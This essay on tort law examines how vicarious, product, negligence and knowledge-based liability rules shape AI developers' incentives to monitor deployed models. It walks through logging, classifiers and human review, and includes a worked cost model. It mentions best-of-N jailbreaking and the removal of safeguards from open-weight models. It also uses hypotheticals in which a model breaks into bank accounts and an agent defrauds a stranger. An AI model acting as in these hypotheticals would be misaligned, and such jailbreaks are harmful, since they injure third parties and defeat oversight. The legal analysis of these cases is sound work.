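# Vicarious liability and developers' incentives to monitor deployed AI models

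## Liability for harm done by another, and what monitoring a deployed model involves

Vicarious liability is the legal rule that makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness. Artificial intelligence (AI) models now do work that employees used to do, such as answering customers, writing software and placing orders, often with nobody checking each step. When a model's output or actions injure somebody, a court has to decide who pays. If no statute settles the matter, the court can borrow from older rules about employees, products, people under supervision and animals.

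A company that monitors a model after releasing it may be able to prevent harm, but what its staff observe may later be used as evidence against the company. How closely a company monitors its model will therefore depend partly on the liability rule it expects a court to apply.

### A tort suit in outline

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue for money. In the United States, judges have made most tort law state by state, so there are fifty closely related versions. English tort law has the same origins. EU countries mostly write their tort rules into national codes, but they share a set of rules for defective products.

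Take a courier company whose driver runs a red light on the afternoon round and breaks a cyclist's leg. To win against the driver, the cyclist must prove four things:

- Duty: the driver owed her reasonable care. This is rarely in dispute, because the law imposes a general duty on everyone not to injure people or damage property through carelessness.
- Breach: he fell short of that care.
- Causation: her leg would not have broken otherwise, and the injury was of a kind he could have foreseen.
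- Damage: she suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Foreseeability is hard to judge, especially when a third person intervenes, as when a driver leaves the keys in a van and a thief takes it and hits a cyclist. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern tendency is to excuse someone like the driver only if the misuse was unforeseeable. They add that AI companies will find this hard to argue, since many have publicly warned about misuse of their models. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, on policy grounds, and could do the same for AI companies.

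If the cyclist wins, she gets compensatory damages, which cover losses such as hospital bills, missed wages and pain. She may also get punitive damages, which punish especially blameworthy conduct, for instance if the courier's managers knew that the van's brakes were failing and sent it out anyway to save on repairs. Most viable claims settle before judgment, but each side in a US suit can usually demand the other's documents before trial, so the cyclist would probably get the repair records.

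The red light makes this a case of negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careful. If the courier stores blasting explosives overnight in its city depot and they go off despite every precaution, the company is still liable. Judges treat few activities this way. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that building the most powerful AI models could conceivably become one of them, but they noted that courts are reluctant to add more and typically do not hold a manufacturer strictly liable in this way once the dangerous object has left its possession.

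Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault. If a courier company's driver runs a red light while doing his job and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company as well as the driver, and the company is more likely to have the money. The company is liable even if it hired him with care, trained him and serviced the van. But unlike in the explosives case, the company is liable only if the driver did something wrong. If he was driving properly and the cyclist swerved into him, the company owes nothing.

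The cyclist can also sue the company for its own negligence if its managers set a timetable that nobody could keep without speeding. She could bring this claim alongside the vicarious one, but it requires evidence of what the managers knew and did, whereas the vicarious claim requires evidence of what the driver did and whether he was at work at the time.

### Four rules for answering for something else

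Four existing liability rules are the main candidates for covering harm done by AI. Only employer liability is vicarious in the narrow sense. The other three are similar because they also make one party liable for harm done by something it sells, oversees or keeps.

- Employer liability, which lawyers call *respondeat superior*, makes an employer vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. It is the rule that makes the courier pay for the red light.
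- Product liability makes a business that sells a defective product pay for injuries the defect causes, so if the van's brakes failed because of a bad design, the cyclist can sue the van's manufacturer. People often call this rule strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state.
- Negligent supervision is liability for one's own failure to take reasonable care in overseeing another. The courier would face it if customers had complained for months about the driver's speeding and no manager had acted.
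- Animal owners' liability is strict for wild animals. For domestic ones the traditional scienter rule makes it strict only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the animal was unusually dangerous, so if the driver's dog bites a customer, much depends on what the driver already knew about its temper.

These rules were not designed for AI and fit it only loosely. Employment, for example, is a branch of the law of agency, which requires two persons. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control. A model is not a legal person and cannot agree to anything. But a developer may have far more control over a model than a courier company has over a driver.

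An AI case also tends to involve more parties than a road accident. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service (such as a bank's chat assistant), and the user uses that service. One company may be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

Two hypothetical cases from van der Merwe and colleagues differ in who seems to be at fault. In one, a user tells a model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. No person committed the harmful act, and the nearest thing to a wrongdoer is the model. In the other, a developer releases a model without decent safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a computer worm. That developer looks more like a driver who left the keys in a van, making it easy to steal. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the developer in both cases is liable under existing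 negligence law if it failed to take reasonable precautions.

### From log to ban to new model

Post-deployment monitoring means everything a developer does to observe and correct a model in use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have both described their monitoring, and the main steps are much the same.

Monitoring starts with a log. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through an API, which lets one company's software call another's. According to *Your data*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone's safety depends on it. The logs may include prompts and responses.

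Software then examines the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that look for particular violations during a conversation. If a classifier flags a user who seems to want spam or malware, the system can steer the answer by adding to the model's standing instructions (its "system prompt"), and in a narrow set of cases it can block the answer. A slower check summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for a whole account. This is meant to catch misuse such as automated influence operations, where each message looks innocent by itself. The classifiers process trillions of tokens, or word fragments, so staff could never read more than a small fraction of the traffic.

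OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. A reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it for closer review or find a violation.

If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI aims to cut off access at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones, and the user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk against structured criteria. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible danger to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. It keeps that test flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat.

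The staff then use what they learn to change the product. At Anthropic, they can adjust the reward models, which score a model's answers during training, or rewrite the system prompt of a deployed model. A developer's most drastic option is to take the model down, which can happen quickly. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and removed it from use on June 12, along with the related model Mythos 5.

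The companies' own accounts explain how the process is supposed to run, but give no figures for how many flags people read or how much the classifiers miss. Still, the process clearly generates many records, which may include a stored conversation, a classifier's result and a reviewer's decision. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an additional record for its most capable models, a log of every time a reviewer opens a customer's retained data, which the reviewer cannot alter. These records would be very useful to a lawyer trying to establish what a company knew and when.

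### What the developer can see

All of this depends on the developer having access to the traffic, and it often has less than one might expect.

A developer sees most when the model runs on its own servers and people reach it through a website or an API. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that such a developer can continuously monitor the model, modify its behaviour and suspend users. It also keeps control of customised versions that other businesses make through the API. A common limitation is that when users reach the model through a deployer, the developer may see the text without knowing which user it came from. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lets deployers choose whether to pass on user IDs, and advises scrambling them first.

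Some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts. Under these terms, OpenAI does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot read them. Automated checks still run, but they have traditionally examined each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law, and Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results under its own zero data retention contracts. The customer also takes on some of the responsibility, since it must ensure that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

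Checking requests one at a time misses attacks that are only visible across many requests. Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt, hoping that one will get through. For that reason, the company announced that from June 9, 2026, customers would have to let it retain their data for 30 days to use its most capable models. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this requirement difficult.

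Both companies have since looked for ways to avoid the problem. In August, OpenAI previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across related interactions and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar design. The logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software scans them, and the flags go to the customer's security staff. The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses, and that the cloud provider operates the safeguards for customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments.

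Monitoring software can detect a dangerous pattern, but the person who investigates it may work for the deployer rather than the developer. Both developers give confidentiality as the reason, which is plausible given the duties of banks, hospitals and law firms. But the developer's staff can't see the flagged material because of a contract term, which the developer has some power to change. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

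A model that runs on a customer's own machines can be harder for its developer to monitor. Google sells a version of its cloud that is "air-gapped", meaning cut off from outside networks. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported that defence and intelligence users can now ask Google's Gemini model about their own text, audio and video inside such a system, and that the data stays within their perimeter. Google presumably knows who the customer is and what Google supplied, but it will learn what the model does there only if the customer tells it.

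With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run, the developer may not know who has a copy. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that fears its model might encourage vulnerable people to kill themselves. If the developer hosts the model, it can watch for such conversations, direct the user to mental health support and correct the model. If it has published the parameters and discovers the flaw afterwards, it can do nothing about the copies already in circulation, and anyone with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards it trained in. Open release lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings in ways that an API does not allow, which helps them find flaws in general but does not show them what a particular copy did to a particular person.

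A developer has legal reasons both to monitor more and to monitor less. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that precautions reduce the number of injuries and also the risk that a court will call the developer careless when an injury happens anyway. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote that piece, warns in the later article that the prospect of liability can be expected to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, although society relies heavily on them to do so. Both may well be right, because monitoring can prevent a harm but can also help to trace it to the developer and prove that the developer knew of the danger and was in control. Whether a developer is better off monitoring will depend on the liability rule.

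## How monitoring changes what a developer expects to pay

A developer cannot know in advance which harms its model will do or which victims will sue, so it has to reason in averages. A simple formula for its expected cost is

K(m) = c(m) + p(m) · L(m) · D

Here m is the amount of monitoring, c is its cost, p is the chance that the model causes a serious harm, L is the chance that the developer is liable for such a harm, and D is the damages the developer would then pay.

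This extends a standard formula in the economics of tort law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds the cost of care, x, to the expected harm, p(x)h, where h is the size of the harm and p(x) is its probability after somebody spends x on preventing it. The best level of care minimizes that sum. L makes the developer's own sum different, because the developer pays nothing for a harm that never leads to liability, even though the victim loses just as much. Monitoring changes both p and L.

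### Four effects

Suppose a swindler uses a chat model to write emails that trick pensioners out of their savings. If the developer's classifiers detect the pattern and its staff ban the account, fewer pensioners lose money. This is the prevention effect, and it lowers p.

The tracing effect raises L. A pensioner swindled by email has only the email, and probably nothing in it shows that a model wrote it. If the developer stored the conversation, investigators who find the swindler's account can match its text to the email. If the developer stored nothing, the pensioner may never learn that it was involved. The effect is weaker when the victim used the product directly. Someone who took bad advice from ChatGPT knows whose model it was, though a log may still prove what the model wrote.

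The knowledge effect also raises L, but only if liability depends on what the developer knew. For example, if a reviewer looked at the swindler's account three weeks before the worst of the fraud and left it open, the pensioners' lawyer could use the reviewer's notes as evidence of what the developer knew.

Finally, some liability rules depend on whether the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. Records of a developer steering answers, rewriting system prompts and suspending accounts are good evidence that it had control. This is the control effect, and it also raises L.

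If the damages for each harm (D) stay the same, monitoring raises the developer's expected payments to victims whenever the chance of being liable for a harm (L) rises by a larger factor than the probability of harm (p) falls. For example, a developer that halves the number of harms but triples its chance of being liable for each one will pay victims 50% more on average, plus the cost of monitoring.

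The effects on L can also compound, because a victim may have to both find the developer and prove that it knew. Suppose monitoring raises the chance of finding the developer from 40% to 90% and the chance of proving knowledge from 10% to 80%. If the two are independent, L rises from 4% to 72%, and monitoring would have to prevent about 94% of harms to keep expected payments from rising.

### A worked example

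This example uses hypothetical figures. An AI model might cause $100m of harm, for which a liable developer would pay exactly $100m in damages. Monitoring costs $1m and cuts the probability of the harm from 4% to 2%. The expected harm is $4m without monitoring and $2m with it. Adding the $1m spent on monitoring brings the second figure to $3m, so society is $1m better off if the developer monitors. The developer's own costs depend on the liability rule, as the table shows.

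| Liability rule | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability; victims trace every harm | $4m | $3m | Monitoring |
| Strict liability; victims trace 40% of harms without monitoring, 90% with it | $1.6m | $2.8m | Not monitoring |
| Liability only with proof of knowledge; victims trace every harm and prove knowledge in 10% of cases without monitoring, 80% with it | $0.4m | $2.6m | Not monitoring |
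| Negligence, with monitoring as the standard of care; tracing at 40% and 90% | $1.6m | $1m | Monitoring |

### When the developer pays for every harm

In the first row L is always 1, so the developer's costs are the same as society's and it monitors.

Economists worked out much of the reasoning for this case by studying employers. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, compared vicarious liability with a rule under which only the worker pays. If workers could pay any judgment and contracts cost nothing to write, the choice would hardly matter, because employer and worker could agree on who bears the loss. But many workers can't pay. If a courier company's driver has $20,000 and does $500,000 of damage, and only the driver is liable, the driver and the company together avoid paying $480,000. The driver then has too little reason to be careful, and the company has little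 reason to press for more care. The company also puts too many vans on the road, because it doesn't bear the full cost of the damage they do.

Vicarious liability puts the loss back on the company, but how well this works depends on what the company can observe. If it can cheaply observe how the driver drives, Sykes explains, it can give orders and dismiss anyone who disobeys. If it only learns that an accident has happened, it has to tie pay to accidents. A driver who dislikes risk will want higher wages to accept those terms, and a driver with no money has little to lose. Spot checks fall between these two cases.

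A model is an extreme case of a worker who can't pay, since it has no savings or wages. A developer cannot fine it or offer it a bonus, and can only observe and correct it. By this reasoning, the case for making the developer pay is strongest when the developer hosts the model on its own servers, and much weaker when an open-weight model runs on someone else's.

A developer also learns from monitoring which dangers are worth fixing. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether liability gives people the right incentives to learn about dangers. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, report his conclusion that under strict liability, injurers acquire as much information as is good for society and then take the right amount of care.

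A variation on the example shows why. Suppose a flaw has a 4% chance of causing harm, and the harm is equally likely to be $10m or $190m. A fix costs $3m and halves the probability. A developer that doesn't know how large the harm would be would leave the flaw alone, since the fix prevents only $2m of harm on average, and its expected cost is $4m. If it investigates first, it will fix the flaw only when the harm would be $190m. Its expected cost is then $0.4m if the harm would be $10m and $6.8m if it would be $190m, or $3.6m on average. The investigation is worth $0.4m to society, and it is worth the same to a developer that pays for every harm.

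Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insured company may prefer not to know its own risk, under strict liability as well as negligence. A company that doesn't know its risk can buy cover at a price based on the average. Once it finds out, it pays more if its risk is above average and less if it is below. A risk-averse company may therefore choose not to find out, even though the knowledge would help it take better precautions. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies have less reason to worry about this uncertainty, so the argument probably applies better to a small private developer than to a widely held one. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also assume that courts work perfectly, which excludes the possibility that matters most in the second row of the table.

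### When monitoring helps victims find the developer

In the second row the developer is still strictly liable, but victims trace only 40% of harms to it if it keeps no logs. Its expected payments without monitoring are 4% × 40% × $100m, or $1.6m. With monitoring they are 2% × 90% × $100m, or $1.8m, and the cost of monitoring brings the total to $2.8m.

Two problems discourage the developer from monitoring. First, many harms go untraced anyway, so preventing them is worth less to the developer. Even if logs had no effect on tracing and the rate stayed at 40%, monitoring would save the developer only $0.8m in damages, less than its $1m cost. The second problem is worse. Logs allow more harms to be traced, so the developer would pay victims $1.8m with monitoring, compared with $1.6m without it, and would turn monitoring down even if it were free.

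Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified this problem in the policing of company crime. Suppose a company is automatically guilty whenever a salesperson bribes a customer. Internal audits deter some bribery, because staff expect to be caught. But audits also uncover the bribes that still take place, and prosecutors may obtain the findings. If the second effect is larger than the first, strict liability gives the company a reason to audit less. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compared strict vicarious liability with rules that are more lenient toward companies that police themselves.

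The analogy with AI is imperfect because salespeople stop bribing customers for fear of losing their jobs, whereas a developer has to block or correct a model directly. The threat of a ban may still deter some users. The analogy is closest when the harm is hard to trace, as it is with bribery. By contrast, a cyclist hit by a courier company's van can read the company's name on the side, so the company gains little by not keeping records of its drivers' routes.

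Higher damages do not solve the problem. If D doubles to $200m, the developer's expected cost is $3.2m without monitoring and $4.6m with it, so the advantage of not monitoring grows from $1.2m to $1.4m. To solve the problem, damages would have to be higher specifically for harms that are harder to trace.

Courts could instead make it riskier for developers to keep no records. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes assigning liability according to how a person and an AI system interacted, accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence of the interaction is genuinely unavailable. But it adds that missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. In the example, monitoring becomes cheaper than not monitoring once a developer without logs expects to be liable for more than 70% of the harms it causes. That would be a large increase from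 40%, and a court can hold missing logs against a developer only if someone has already identified that developer.

### When liability depends on what the developer knew

In the third row, victims can always trace the harm to the developer, but it is liable only if they prove that it knew of the danger. Without monitoring, they prove this in one case in ten, and the developer expects to pay $0.4m. With monitoring, they prove it in eight cases in ten, and the developer expects to pay $1.6m in damages and $1m for monitoring, or $2.6m in total. The developer gains even more from not monitoring here than in the second row, because nine claims in ten then fail.

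Most legal systems limit this bargain through constructive knowledge, treating a company as if it knew what a reasonable company would have found out. With these numbers, the developer would monitor if it expected to lose more than 65% of cases without monitoring.

*Operational Agency* (2026) compares developers with the operator of a tugboat in an old negligence case, who had failed to get the means of learning about a danger. It argues that a developer is in a weaker position than the operator if it ignores signals of risk already in its logs and assessments. That seems right, but the fault lies in ignoring the signals, so a developer that acts on them has less to fear from the comparison. Still, no developer can act correctly on every signal. With so much traffic to check, reviewers will sometimes dismiss one that later looks damning, which leaves a record that a developer with no reviewers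 would not have.

Knowledge can also increase D by exposing the developer to punitive damages. In the first row, victims trace every harm and monitoring saves the developer $1m. That saving would disappear if monitoring records raised average damages above $150m while damages against a developer that had not monitored stayed at $100m.

### When monitoring is the standard of care

Under negligence, the first thing to settle is whether reasonable care includes monitoring.

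Under Judge Learned Hand's well-known test, quoted in Harvard's online guide *legal theory*, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. The test comes from a case about a barge that broke away while the Connors company's bargee, who should have been looking after it, was not aboard. Hand concluded that the risk outweighed the burden of keeping a man on board because the winds were strong, the harbour was busy and the cargo was valuable. In the worked example, $1m of monitoring prevents $2m of expected harm, so a court applying Hand's test should find a developer negligent if it doesn't monitor.

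The fourth row assumes that courts do this, and keeps the tracing rates at 40% without monitoring and 90% with it. A developer that doesn't monitor is careless and expects to pay $1.6m. A developer that monitors pays only the $1m for monitoring. More victims can still trace their harm to it through its logs, but it owes them nothing because it has taken reasonable care.

This depends on courts recognising careful monitoring. Suppose they wrongly find a monitoring developer careless in a fraction e of the cases that victims trace to it. The developer's expected cost in millions of dollars is then 1 + 1.8e, which exceeds 1.6 if e is more than one third. The error rate could be that high, because after a death a jury may see the one conversation that a reviewer dismissed but not the thousands of similar ones that turned out to be harmless.

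A negligence rule can also fail to make a developer monitor because too few victims trace their harm to it. If victims traced fewer than a quarter of harms to a developer without logs, it would expect to pay less than the $1m cost of monitoring, so it would not monitor even if courts never made mistakes. If courts decided that reasonable care did not include monitoring, a developer that skipped it would owe nothing and save the $1m.

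According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, Shavell's 1992 article considered several versions of negligence and also found that the incentive to learn about risk depends on their details. In some versions, a court looks only at the care the injurer took. In others, it also considers the injurer's decision whether to learn about the risk. If a court asks only whether an AI developer responded sensibly to the dangers it knew about, it would not find a developer that knew about none negligent.

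Negligence can also give injurers too strong an incentive to acquire information, because anyone who meets the standard avoids liability altogether. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute this finding to another 1992 article by Kaplow and Shavell. The incentive is also excessive in the example if victims trace every harm, because monitoring cuts the developer's expected cost from $4m to $1m but society's only from $4m to $3m. This excess may be tolerable for developers that currently have reasons not to monitor.

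### Models with a developer and a user

In the worked example, only the developer's care matters. But users can often catch an AI model's mistakes, and some recent economic models of AI liability are used to study how to give both developers and users a reason to be careful.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, imagine an expert, such as a doctor, who chooses between an established drug and a riskier operation. The operation benefits the doctor, but in bad cases it harms the patient more than it benefits the doctor. An AI model recommends one of the two. If the information behind the recommendation is sound, the recommendation is correct. If the model has hallucinated, meaning it has produced something plausible but false, the recommendation is right only half the time. A model with sound information 80% of the time is therefore right 90% of the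 time.

The doctor can pay to check the recommendation. In an earlier version by De Chiara and colleagues (2025), a check catches a hallucination only some of the time and never raises a false alarm. The developer can spend money to make the model more accurate, but the doctor cannot see how much.

If the doctor is liable for harm, she has the right incentives to use the model and to check it. If the developer is liable, the doctor has less reason to check the model, since the developer will pay for the mistake. She may also use the model less, because she can foresee that she won't bother to check it and that a failed operation would still damage her reputation.

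However, making the doctor liable weakens the developer's incentive to improve the model's accuracy. The doctor cannot observe accuracy, so only liability gives the developer a reason to improve it. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is the better choice only when it is critical to get users to check. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need their checks, the developer should be liable. Before that point, improving accuracy can backfire because users may stop checking while their checks are still worthwhile. If users get better at checking, the developer may also spend too little on accuracy.

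In this model, the user does the monitoring and the developer's only safety decision comes before release, so the model cannot establish whether a developer should keep logs. But it suggests that p also depends on users. If a liability rule makes a developer monitor more and its users check less, the probability of harm will fall by less than the developer's efforts alone would suggest. De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer escapes liability if the user failed to check. Someone would have to record users' checks, and the paper warns that such a rule can require a lot of information that a court can verify.

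In Chan's (2026) model in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, the best liability rule depends on that record and may be strict liability, negligence, something in between or no liability at all. The AI acts as the doctor. When a patient gets worse, the AI may have made an error, the patient may not have followed the treatment, or the disease may simply have progressed. If the record separates these causes, the law can make the AI's errors expensive and get close to the ideal level of care. If it doesn't, a payment large enough to deter the AI's errors also insures patients who ignore their treatment.

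Chan adds that developers can design the record on which their own future liability depends, and calls this "algorithmic defensive design". The worked example, under strict liability with tracing at 40% and 90%, can show how this might apply to monitoring if the developer can also buy a filter that blocks some dangerous answers and stores nothing. The filter costs $0.2m, cuts the probability of harm from 4% to 3% and leaves tracing at 40%. The developer buys it because its expected cost is now $1.4m, lower than with full monitoring or with none. Society's cost falls from $4m to $3.2m, but full monitoring would reduce it to $3m. The developer would be doing some real safety work, but would also have a financial reason to keep no record of it.

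## Employer liability: when a company answers for its workers' wrongs

Employer liability makes a courier company pay for the harm when its driver runs a red light on the job, however carefully it supervises its drivers. If courts extended the rule to AI models, monitoring would save a developer money only by preventing harm, which looks like the right incentive. But a court would first have to decide that the developer was something like the model's employer. Much of the evidence for that would be evidence that the developer controlled the model, and monitoring creates such evidence.

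### What the victim has to prove

A cyclist who sues the courier company must show that the driver committed a tort, was the company's employee, and was acting within the scope of his employment at the time.

To prove the tort, the plaintiff must make the ordinary negligence case against the driver. Whether he was an employee depends largely on control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an employee as an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. A shop assistant usually fits this definition. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* gives the contrasting example of an electrician who comes to fix the shop's lights, sets his own hours and fees, and uses his own tools. He is typically an independent contractor, and the shop is not normally liable for his mistakes.

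Under Section 7.07 of the Restatement, the scope of employment includes work the employer assigned and other conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an "independent course of conduct" that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

It can be hard to tell whether a worker was acting for the employer, as in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012). Ian Gray worked for Gulf on a gas compressor in Mexico and stayed in a hotel across the border in Yuma, Arizona. Gulf paid for his room, meals and rental car. One evening he drove to a restaurant with a colleague, and on the way back he made an improper left turn and hit Aaron Engler's motorcycle. Engler argued that everything Gray did in Yuma served Gulf, since he was there only to work and had to eat. The court disagreed. It looked at control at the moment of the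 accident and held that Gulf was not liable, because Gulf did not control where, when or whether Gray had dinner.

### Why careful supervision is no defence

If Gray had hit the motorcycle while driving to the site during paid hours, Gulf would have had a much weaker defense. Proof that it had checked his driving would not have helped, because Engler's claim would have depended only on whether Gray was careless and whether he was doing his job at the time.

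In the earlier formula, an employer's care can reduce the probability of harm (p) but not the chance of liability (L), because care is no defence once harm has happened. The tracing effect remains, but the knowledge effect mostly disappears, because a victim who can win on the worker's conduct alone doesn't need a reviewer's notes. The notes would matter mainly if the victim wanted punitive damages or also sued the company for negligent supervision.

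It is unclear how much supervision helps. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of managing human agents, including monitoring, will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic. They point out that AI agents mostly act by sending requests to other companies' servers through APIs. This limits what the agents can do, arguably more firmly than the law can discipline a human agent. Both views could be right about different harms. For example, an API can refuse an unauthorised payment, but it won't reveal that an authorised one was part of a fraud.

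### Who would employ an AI agent?

Under the Restatement, nobody would be liable as a computer program's principal. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) quotes a Restatement comment that a program cannot be a principal or an agent. Programs are "at present" instrumentalities of the people who use them, and if one malfunctions, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

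Lior emphasizes the words "at present". The American Law Institute published the comment in 2006, and she thinks it no longer fits AI. She would amend it to make a human principal strictly liable for an AI system's harmful acts, as an employer is for an employee's torts, because the AI itself can never pay and somebody behind it should.

Lior compares two ways to identify that somebody. A court could look for whoever sent the AI on the particular task, as Israeli agency law suggests. Or it could look for whoever has the greatest capacity to monitor, supervise and guide the AI, which she regards as the American approach. She prefers the second because that party is best placed to decide whether to improve the system or pay for the harm it does.

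For a model on the developer's own servers, Lior's test will often point to the developer. But suppose a travel company gives the model access to its booking system and writes its instructions, and a customer then asks it for a cheap week in Lisbon. The developer can retrain the model, the travel company can take away its access, and only the customer knows exactly what trip she wants. *AI Agents are not ready* raises the basic objection that agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. The Restatement does allow several "coprincipals" to appoint an agent for the same transaction, but that would fit the travel company and its customer only loosely. It would hardly fit the developer, which doesn't know about the trip.

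According to Brady's *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would also treat some AI systems as employees. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Diamantis proposed that a company should count as an algorithm's employer if it has substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. His main argument is that treating software as a mere tool would give companies a reason to automate that is unrelated to whether software does the job better. A bank is liable when a clerk cheats a customer, but if it replaces the clerk with software, it may escape liability for the same act.

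This seems to me the best argument for extending the rule, though it applies more directly to the deployer than to the developer, because the deployer is the bank that got rid of the clerk.

### What courts and legislatures have done

Courts have held companies liable for AI without treating it as an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after he had travelled. Desai and Riedl quote the airline's defence that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It held the airline, as the deployer, liable for negligence because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not have to consider whether the chatbot's developer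 should pay too.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for other companies, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The agent in this theory is Workday, not its software, and the ruling relied on discrimination statutes that treat an employer's agent as an employer. Because the ruling depended on the task the employers had delegated, on that reasoning monitoring its software less would not help Workday avoid being treated as an agent.

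California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still establish a claim, and the company can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore does not create vicarious liability, but it removes one possible advantage of leaving a model unmonitored, since the developer cannot use the model's autonomy as a defence.

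English lawyers have addressed the question more directly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted for the taskforce by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce largely kept the position in its earlier draft. On that view, nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's own acts, because a system that is not a legal person cannot commit a tort. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* mentions that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform,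 had raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, which would reopen the question.

An employer remains liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* This leaves roughly the gap that worries Diamantis, in which a bank is vicariously liable for a clerk who misuses a chatbot but not for a chatbot that has replaced the clerk. "Non-delegable" duties, which a body cannot discharge by giving the work to somebody else, may close part of the gap. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which may have to compensate a patient and then seek a contribution from a developer that was at fault.

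The statement does not bind judges, but one of its ideas conflicts with the American control test. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does without that input. The English approach thus treats a model's independence as a reason to hold the developer liable rather than the user, whereas a control test treats it as a sign that the model is less like an employee.

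### Cases that strain the analogy

Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability would be a poor foundation for AI law, and he tests it against a series of hypothetical cases. His view may carry some weight with judges, since his Berkman Klein Center profile lists him as associate reporter of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

In one hypothetical case, a user sends an AI agent to buy supplies for a party. While browsing, the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. Because the fraud didn't help to get the supplies, it looks like an independent course of conduct, and neither the user nor the developer would be vicariously liable. If it had helped, a court could call it part of the job.

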